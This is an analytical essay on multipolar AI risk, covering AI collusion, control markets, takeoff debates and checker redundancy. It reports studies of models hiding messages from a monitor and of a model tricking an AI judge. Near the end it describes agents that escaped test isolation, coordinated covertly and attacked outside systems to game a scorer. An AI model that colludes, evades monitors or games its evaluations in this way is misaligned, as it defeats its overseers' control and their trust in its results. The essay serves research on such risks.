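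*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI will keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that in several such scenarios, technology progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. But people who are losing their incomes still have votes at first, and might use them to slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to discourage such a slowdown.

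The argument is less convincing if every AI remains loyal to a human. The AIs' owners would then still have power, and the danger would be rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work may be too fast, extensive and complicated for even the owners to supervise. That is plausible, but it makes their conclusion depend on a failure of supervision, which alignment researchers also study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a danger that no single agent or event causes. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come downstream, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

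### Trouble for both sides

These arguments create a problem for Friendly AI. One aligned AI could solve the farmers' dilemma by making both of them hold back, but only if it had power over both. If several developers each succeed in aligning an AI with themselves, they are in the same position as the farmers. They would have solved the technical problem but would still need to find a way to get along.

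Having many AIs doesn't guarantee safety either. Hammond and colleagues point out that plans for AIs to check one another, as Drexler's services do, fail if the AIs collude. Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could prevent collusion fairly easily, for example by limiting communication between systems and training them differently. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether these measures work.

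An experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) suggests that secret communication between AIs needs testing. They asked language models to hide messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. Because the models were told to hide messages, the experiment measured their ability to do so rather than their inclination.

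Hammond and colleagues tested whether a model would choose to trick an AI judge. They trained Llama 2, a small Meta model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can trick a language model. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When it expected another AI to do the scoring, it tried the trick in 4% of cases, and sometimes got a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it expected a human. Nobody had told it to cheat, although the training had given it the idea. A 4% rate is low, but an overseer in a busy market might judge millions of pieces of work, so it could still face many such attempts.

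Having many AIs also protects people less if the systems are alike. If ten companies build their products on the same model, all ten products may have the same flaw. And models that each pass a safety test can still be dangerous together, because someone can split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model.

### Governing the market

If the danger comes from how AIs interact, people could try to regulate the interactions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes this for a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, first appears in a network of AIs instead of a single system. The paper calls this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*.

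One example is a financial report produced by four AI agents. The first divides up the work, the second finds news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth runs code to look for trends. The first then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough specialists and a good way to find them, such a network might eventually handle any task. That could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. It might also happen without anyone noticing, because developers test agents one at a time.

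The hypothesis relies partly on the limits of single agents. At the time, most models could complete software tasks half the time only if the tasks took a person less than three hours. METR, a non-profit that runs such tests, has since estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). This makes it less likely that general ability will appear only in networks of agents. The argument from cost still holds, because few companies would pay for the best available model to do routine work such as sorting invoices.

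Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another inside a controlled market with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Controlled access to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only reliable agents | Resistance to manipulation, a working off switch, alignment of each agent |
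| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules miss | Human inspectors, practice attacks, searches for unusually capable groups |
| Regulation | Bring in outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Under one mechanism, an agent would have to pay a deposit before taking on a risky job, and would lose it if an independent AI judge found that the agent had been malicious or negligent. This partly answers the worry that a powerful AI could escape punishment, since it would have paid in advance. Under another, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee for making the database worse for everyone else. If the number of transactions suddenly jumped, the market would slow down or stop until somebody found out why.

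The case for several layers is mathematical. If each of four layers misses a tenth of the dangers, and their failures are independent, only one danger in 10,000 will get past all of them. If all four miss the same dangers, one in ten will get through. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their scheme needs largely uncorrelated failures. Accidents may cause failures of that kind, but an AI trying to get through would look for a trick that worked on all four layers.

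Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from human institutions. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, insurers charge more for greater risks, and courts can hold a company liable for what its employees do together. These are good precedents, but none of them had to control traders that could copy themselves and act thousands of times a second. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they propose are not yet fully developed in practice.

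They also describe several ways the scheme could fail. The market is useful only if agents can affect the world outside it, and any channel they use for useful work can also be used to do harm. People who check the agents' work may be unable to keep up. Safety tests take time and money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Somebody also has to run the market, and a person, a company or a group of AIs might take control of that operator. An authority that could freeze every important agent in the world would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

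Even so, the proposal gives some support to those who prefer many systems to one. Inspectors can see payments and messages between AIs more easily than a single AI's goals. If someone takes on the job of governing them, many AIs might therefore be easier to govern than one.

### Could aligned AIs solve the problem for us?

Some alignment researchers think most of this work is unnecessary. In their view, if each AI were honest, loyal and far more capable than people, it could solve coordination problems for its principal. A military AI would warn its government that automatic retaliation might kill everyone, including its own leaders. A company's AI would tell the board where the race with its rivals was leading. Only a few governments would need to agree, because a few countries control most of the industry. Their leaders would have a strong reason to agree if their own AI advisers predicted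 that they would otherwise die.

Capable AIs might also have ways of cooperating that people lack. The farmers' AIs could let each other inspect their code, and each could commit to holding back if the other did. If they were copies of the same model, each might treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose A's AI thinks there is a probability *q* that B's AI will choose as it does. Holding back is worth 3*q* and pumping hard is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, but AIs that used it would both get 3.

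The reply is strong against extinction scenarios, which almost everyone would want to avoid, but weaker when somebody gains from the harm. Petrol stations that used copies of one model could rely on the same reasoning to keep their prices high, and an AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

Even highly intelligent AIs can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller's AI offers something that is worthless to the seller, and believes the buyer is equally likely to value it at 10 or at 4. If it asks for just under 10, it will sell half the time and earn about 5 on average. If it asks for just under 4, it will always sell but earn only about 4. It therefore asks for the higher price and loses the sale whenever the buyer's valuation is 4, although both sides would have gained from a deal. A cleverer seller would do the same. The buyer could prove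 its valuation, but a buyer who values the item at 10 has an incentive to hide it. Hammond and colleagues think AIs may find new ways to reveal private information safely, but they note that much of this work is still theoretical.

Timing is also a problem, because companies and governments are already having to decide how fast to build AI and how much to let it do, before they have advisers of the kind this reply describes. They might also trust an AI too early, assuming that because it is excellent at most things, it must be good at avoiding wars too.

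## Could one AI system pull far ahead of all others?

Markets, fines and agreements between AIs matter only while no AI is strong enough to ignore them. If one system could overpower all the others combined, its goals would decide the outcome, as proponents of Friendly AI fear. Whether that could happen depends partly on whether AI progress comes in large steps that one project can keep to itself or in small ones that soon spread to everyone.

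### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small one, might find a few deep insights into intelligence, build an AI that improved itself, and quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. He cited human evolution as part of his evidence. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He argued that a fairly modest change had enormously increased what our species could do, and that chimpanzees had not shared in the gains.

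He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times the size of the one before, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Similarly, AI progress might look unremarkable until it passed the point where it could sustain itself.

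Hanson thought most innovation consists of many small improvements, which people make in different places and spread by trade and imitation. He believed a mind's abilities come more from its huge stock of knowledge and skills than from a clever overall design, and that no project could produce all that knowledge and skill alone.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools that improve each other and plans to use them in secret until it can take over much of the world economy. He argued that investors would be right to doubt this, since real toolmakers depend on other companies' tools and make money by selling their own. Hanson also discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make themselves better at inventing. Other people took up the ideas, and the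 team never got far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't changed the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the inventing.

They disagreed less about speed. Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the whole economy double every few weeks or months, but he didn't expect that growth to happen inside one machine.

Drexler took a position between them in 2019. He expected any one AI system to have less capacity than all the others combined, because developers can run many copies of a successful design and train them for different jobs. He thought that even if private tools put one organisation far ahead, its research could still run without an AI agent in charge. Centralisation might make AI easier to control. Or complementary abilities could be divided among several organisations, which would make them depend on each other and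 could help each see what the others were doing. One company could therefore dominate AI without making the single-agent premise true, although its owners might be as hard to resist as a single AI agent.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, their capability doubles every *T* months, and one is *L* months ahead. At time *t* the leader's capability is 2^(*t*/*T*) and the follower's is 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

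2^(*L*/*T*)

The value of a lead depends on how many doublings fit into it:

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 | about 37,000 |

The first column is closest to the present. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, then rounds the result down to 10. At that rate, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months.

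Doubling an AI's effective compute doesn't necessarily make it twice as capable. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in compute might produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. If the growth is only linear, a fixed lead in time will matter less and less.

The formula also assumes that both projects move at the same speed. If the leader's private tools let it double every two months while the follower still takes four, the lead will grow by another factor of 2⁶/2³, or 8, in a year. But followers can also move faster than the leader did, because they can study its products and avoid its mistakes.

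### Who leads now

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. These figures count models, not companies, so a lead also ends when a company surpasses its own best model.

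The followers aren't far behind either. Some developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The four-month figure may understate the gap, because 8 points is more than six months' progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

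Anthropic also seems to think its rivals are close. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was in the lead.

OpenAI's o1 model provides a small test of the 2008 debate. It was an early "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and Epoch AI says the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The advance sped up the whole field but did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

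Hanson's view also fits the history of the field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Genewein and colleagues say that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

This evidence is weaker against Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which an AI takes over the research. The index can't include models that companies keep secret, and competition among human researchers might not show what happens when AI does most of their work.

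### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has begun to publish estimates of how much of its own research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" the task, completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

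According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure AI's share of the work and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

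AI systems have also improved rapidly on tests of research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful work for a research assistant, but it doesn't require the AI to decide what is worth studying.

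The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and let it share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

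Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the debate, because it suggests that a leading laboratory has valuable knowledge its rivals lack. It doesn't show how long the laboratory can keep that knowledge to itself, or whether those rivals have equally useful secrets.

Even if AI greatly speeds up research, the effect may fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, therefore examines when AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In such an acceleration, AI systems make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The paper distinguishes this from fully automating AI research, which some people had assumed would be enough to cause it.

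A simplified example shows why the two differ. Suppose each doubling of capability makes AI researchers *s* times as productive, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the last. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 4 months. If *s* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, the next two take 3 months and 2.25 months. If *s* is 1.5 and *h* is 2, they take 5.3 months and 7.1 months, so progress slows down even if machines do all the research.

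*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure of the same balance, called the recursive reproduction number. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. This is very close to Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. Speed alone is poor evidence that AI has passed the threshold, because AI could pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could be fast for other reasons.

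When each doubling is quicker than the last, a fixed lead in time puts the leader ahead by a growing factor. In the example where doublings get faster, suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later. After four months the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. After 15 months it has completed more than nine doublings and the follower about four, so the leader is about 50 times ahead, although the follower has made no mistakes. At this pace infinitely many doublings would fit into 16 months, so something must stop the process before then. The final gap depends on how soon that happens.

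Nobody knows the real numbers with much confidence. Two of the paper's nine authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They listed reasons it might fizzle out, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They were least sure how much faster algorithms would improve with more capable models, and called their numerical estimates "very loose".

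### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI could progress from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence. These routes can operate together and reinforce one another. The last column of this table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Route | How it works | What it could mean for one leader |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | The richest developers benefit, but there may be several of them |
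| A new paradigm | Researchers find a very different design or training method | The discoverer could get far ahead if the method stays secret |
| Collectives | Many AIs divide up work, as people do in companies and markets | One owner might control them all, or nobody might |
| Recursive improvement | AI helps to develop better AI | An existing lead could become much more valuable |

A new paradigm or recursive improvement fits Yudkowsky's scenario best. A collective of AIs that works like a market is closer to Hanson's view, although a group of AIs might also act as one agent.

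All four routes may run into obstacles. Research usually becomes harder as a field matures. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. But even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for large experiments and for factories to build better chips.

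MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect AI labour to grow quickly. They estimate that once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, the AI contribution could keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. With 25-fold annual growth, a developer would have about three times as much AI research labour as a rival four months behind.

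These are arguments for rapid progress, but they don't show that one project would get all the benefit. Several laboratories can buy more chips and use AI to do research. Shared obstacles also tend to help followers, because the leader reaches them first and may have to wait while the others catch up. One project would pull far ahead only if it had something its rivals couldn't quickly buy, copy or discover.

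### Why a high score isn't a decisive advantage

Even the best AI needs resources to act, and its rivals may control most of them. Suppose the leading AI is twice as good as its rivals but runs on a fifth of the world's AI computing power. If output is quality multiplied by share of computing power, the leader produces 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, while its rivals together produce 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The leader would have to be four times as good to match them. If it were 400 times as good, it would produce 100 times as much as all its rivals combined.

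This calculation leaves out the possibility that the rest of the world may not cooperate against the leader, and the fact that output can't always be added up. A thousand mediocre codebreakers, for example, may never break a code that one brilliant codebreaker can. The leading AI might also take over its rivals' computing power if it could break into their computers. A fairly small lead could then be decisive, but only if it was in the right ability and the rivals had failed to protect themselves.

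Drexler makes a related point about what Bostrom calls "superpowers", such as exceptional ability at hacking or strategy. Such an ability is a superpower only if the agent has an effective monopoly on it. An AI that hacks better than any human has a superpower against human defenders, but not against AIs of similar ability.

Even a real monopoly doesn't always lead to control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union consolidated its power over Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. America had few bombs at first, and using them would have had enormous political and moral consequences. An AI that didn't care about those consequences might be less hesitant, but it would still need the means to win and to keep what it won.

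### Could one agent stay united?

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in Palladium, argues that an agent couldn't keep control of the world even if it took it, because it could neither preserve its original values nor remain a single agent.

According to this argument, values become unstable because people and AIs define them using concepts that suit the world they know. Eighteenth-century Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but that idea helped create a society in which it is harder to apply. An AI that transformed the world would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

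A world-ruling AI would also need specialised parts, just as a state needs an army, a tax office and spies. Those parts would compete for resources even if they shared the same ultimate goals. A state can unite its factions against a foreign enemy, but a world ruler would have no foreign enemies. The essay therefore predicts that the factions would seek independence and sometimes go to war, which would destroy the ruler's original values.

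The parts might avoid this by inspecting each other's code, as the farmers' AIs could, and proving that they will cooperate. The essay argues, however, that self-reference limits what formal systems can prove. Gödel showed, for example, that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The essay adds that MIRI spent years looking for designs that could provably keep their goals, and failed.

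But an agent can be reliable even if there are limits on what it can prove about itself. Engineers build dependable aircraft without proving that every part will work. Löb's theorem, which the essay also cites, can even help agents cooperate. In 2014, researchers associated with MIRI used it to show that two suitable programs will cooperate if each is written to do so when it can prove that the other will. MIRI's failure to solve the general problem shows that it is hard but doesn't show that it is impossible.

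The comparison with states is better evidence, since large organisations do develop factions. But an AI could copy itself exactly and inspect its parts in ways that no government can, so it might stay united for much longer. Even an agent that controlled the world for ten years before falling apart could do permanent damage.

The essay itself says, "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction." Its argument therefore counts against the original plan of Friendly AI more than against the fear behind it. If agents can't keep their values, nobody should rely on a benevolent one to protect people indefinitely, but a hostile one might still last long enough to kill them.

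### What would support each side

Hanson's view predicts that new methods will keep spreading quickly even when AI does most of the research. The clearest support for it would be a period when progress became much faster but the lead still changed hands among several companies. Observers would have to compare *L* with *T*, since a constant four-month lead becomes a much larger gap in capability if the doubling time falls from four months to two weeks. If AI also helped followers catch up faster, *L* could fall along with *T*, and the gap in capability might stay small.

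Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one laboratory's lead, measured in doublings, kept growing and its rivals couldn't reproduce its results. It would gain more if the laboratory's progress accelerated while its staff and computing power stayed the same, because that would suggest the AI itself was the cause. Laboratories are now adding chips and staff while also using more AI, so the effects are hard to separate. The METR note asks laboratories to publish more of the data that would help separate them.

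Public scores might arrive too late to show that one system was pulling ahead. If a model's capability doubled every two weeks, it could double six times, becoming 64 times as capable, between editions of an index that Epoch updated every three months. To notice in time, outsiders would need regular access to the laboratories' unreleased models.

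## Would many AI systems act together as one agent?

Even if no AI system pulls far ahead of the others, people could face something like a single powerful agent if many systems acted together against them. Drexler noted in 2019 that people discussing AI safety informally often assumed they could, or even must, treat a group of rational AI agents as one larger agent. He called the case for this "extraordinarily weak". The dispute starts from a theorem about rational choice.

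### What the theorem requires

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that a rational agent's preferences between gambles should meet:

- Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
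- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

They proved that any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Suppose a delivery service gives an on-time parcel a utility of 1 and a lost parcel a utility of 0. If it is indifferent between a parcel that will certainly be late and one with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of getting lost, a late parcel has a utility of 0.7. To be consistent, the service must then prefer a route with an 80% chance of on-time delivery and a 20% chance of loss to a route that always delivers late.

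The theorem requires an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't restrict what they are about. A utility function can cover the next thousand years, or it can assign 1 to a correct translation of the current sentence and 0 to everything else.

Drexler pointed out that some systems meet the conditions trivially, such as those that never act or that value all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once meets them too, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. He also had in mind models that answer one question at a time and keep no memory of it, such as translation systems.

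This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves that intelligent systems will be dangerous. It is less reassuring about a system that makes thousands of connected choices over several years, because inconsistency could leave that system much worse off.

### A group that votes in circles

Drexler also argued that a group of rational agents need not be a rational agent itself. Suppose a hospital has three AI services choose a plan for a new wing by majority vote:

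- Service 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Service 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Service 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Services 1 and 3 outvote Service 2 to choose A over B. Services 1 and 2 choose B over C, and Services 2 and 3 choose C over A. Each service is consistent, but the majority's choices form a cycle. No utility function can describe the group's choices, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

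The order of the votes decides the result. If the hospital's manager puts A against B and then the winner against C, the services choose C, but if she starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, they choose A. The group has no settled goal with which to resist her. But an AI that coordinated the services and set the order of the votes would have the same power as the manager.

Drexler argued more simply that a group differs from a single agent because the manager can consult one service without the others, or pay a rival to find faults in that service's plan. This would achieve little if the services were really one agent. The manager may want the services to compete even if competition leaves them worse off as a group.

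However, the services have a reason to stop voting in circles. Suppose they share a budget, have already chosen B, and each change of plan costs $1,000. A majority would pay to switch from B to A, then from A to C, and then from C back to B, so the services would spend $3,000 and end up with the plan they started with. If they all care about the budget, they would gain by finding a better way to decide.

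### How a group could act as one

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that choose consistently. It applies when each member's choices and the group's choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Such a group chooses as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The hospital's services could escape their circle this way. Here are utilities that fit the rankings above:

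| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Service 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Service 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 16 | 13 |

With equal weights, the group chooses B even though a majority prefers A to B, because Service 2's preference for B is much stronger. If Service 3 counts double, C wins with a total of 23, against 18 for A and 16 for B. Changing the weights can change which plan wins, but it can't make the group's preferences circular.

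Harsanyi was writing about how to judge the welfare of a society, not predicting that groups of machines would choose consistently. To get that prediction, we need to add that agents can gain by making binding deals. Suppose two AIs each have 100 units of computing power, and each uses 20 to guard the rest against the other. Together they have 160 units left for useful work. If they could bind themselves to a joint plan, they would have 200, and each could get more of what it wanted.

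If agents can make any deal, including deals that depend on a coin toss, they will keep finding improvements until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Any such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Anyone who opposed the AIs would then in effect face one agent, even if the AIs still ran on separate computers for separate owners.

Drexler claims only that rational agents *need not* form a consistent group, which is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem because the theorem assumes a group that is already consistent. Whether real AIs would act together as one agent depends on whether they could make the necessary deals and would want to.

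Some AIs couldn't make deals with other AIs. Drexler notes that a fixed model, which answers each question and then stops, can't negotiate or change its behaviour to suit another system. A service whose goal ends with its task also has little to gain from a deal about next year. The argument that AIs would act together is much stronger for those that run for a long time and have goals for the future, the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

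Even those AIs might disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose one AI is 80% sure that energy prices will rise and another is 80% sure that they will fall. Both would agree that whichever is right should get more influence over their joint plans. Their weights would then change with events, so no sum with fixed weights would describe what they did. As with the seller who asked too high a price, AIs that keep secrets from each other may also fail to agree on weights at all.

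The theorem also implies that if none of the AIs in a group cares what happens to humans, the group won't care either, however its members' goals are weighted. If one member does care, the group will give human interests some weight, though the other members' goals may often outweigh them.

### Why collusion might be fragile

Drexler considered the case where AIs might want to work together against people. He imagined superintelligent systems that answer questions, any of which might secretly prefer to give misleading answers. He thought that people could still get reliable answers from a group of them, provided they set the group up so that collusion was difficult. His conditions can be arranged like this:

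| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Only a few have to join | Many have to join |
| Defectors | The rest can succeed without them | A single defector can ruin the plan |
| Similarity | They have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Repetition | They meet often and see each other's actions | Each acts once and sees little |
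| Common knowledge | They all know that the conditions above hold | They know little about their shared situation |

He thought developers would have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column. To get a good answer, it makes sense to ask several different systems for proposals and have others criticise them. A fixed system with no memory treats each problem as new, so it can't reward another system for keeping quiet last time. Systems that work on different problems also need different information, and developers can withhold whatever a task doesn't require.

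Drexler discussed a worst case in which superintelligent systems, almost cut off from one another, each infer that the others exist and decide to cooperate with them. He answered that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others were built differently and assigned to expose them, and so would see that collusion was risky.

This answer depends on the critics really being different. If every system correctly concludes that the critics think just as it does, its intelligence makes collusion easier.

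### Ten checkers or one checker ten times

Several AI checkers are more likely to all miss a dangerous plan if they behave identically than if they act independently. Suppose an AI produces such a plan and ten other AIs check it, each with a 30% chance of reporting the danger. If the checkers are independent, the chance that none reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If they behave identically, the chance is 70%, the same as for a single checker. If five run on one model and five on another, and each group behaves identically but independently of the other group, the chance is 0.7², or 49%.

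Real checkers would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plan falls into a blind spot that all ten share. Otherwise, each has an independent 37.5% chance of reporting it, so that its overall chance is still 30%. The chance of silence is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625¹⁰ ≈ 21%

Adding more checkers hardly helps at this point. A hundred of them would still miss the plan 20% of the time, because they would all share the same blind spot.

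The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of protection, such as the four layers of Tomašev and colleagues' controlled market. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though the overlap varies notably. They recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different situations from the others. In the example of the checkers, adding an exact copy of a checker leaves the chance that no checker reports at 70%, while adding an independent one that reports only 10% of the time reduces it to 63%.

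Adding independent checkers also produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, about 40% of those plans will draw at least one objection from a group of ten. People who hear that many objections may start to ignore them, so Drexler's design needs a good way to tell which objections are right and somebody with the authority to act on those.

### The Hugging Face incident

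In July 2026, many AI agents cooperated in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

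OpenAI let three people from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the cooperation to an agent with an impossible task. The agent discovered that it could leave messages in the agents' shared service for installing software, and asked for help there. Other agents found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

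The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

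One of the agents directed hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents set up mailboxes, appointed owners for shared equipment and gave each other the right to veto risky steps. Some signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the rest. One concluded "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" after noting that the information would be valuable to many others and that its own prospects were already poor.

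That is close to choosing by a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the agents did not make binding deals to get this result. METR found very few explicit trades, and nobody could force an agent to keep a promise. Most agents shared their findings without asking for anything in return, and METR didn't notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The agents still fell well short of acting as one. They duplicated work, got into conflicts and overwrote one another's files. One gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and went ahead when nobody replied. METR never saw the agents find the general method of cheating they were looking for, and couldn't tell how much the coordination had helped them. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board at all.

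These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says it stands by its conclusions. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them.

### Shared training, shared tasks and shared goals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. Some models had also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and training had reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the experimental model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication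 became much more common as the run progressed. The agents therefore already had some training in cooperation before the July attack.

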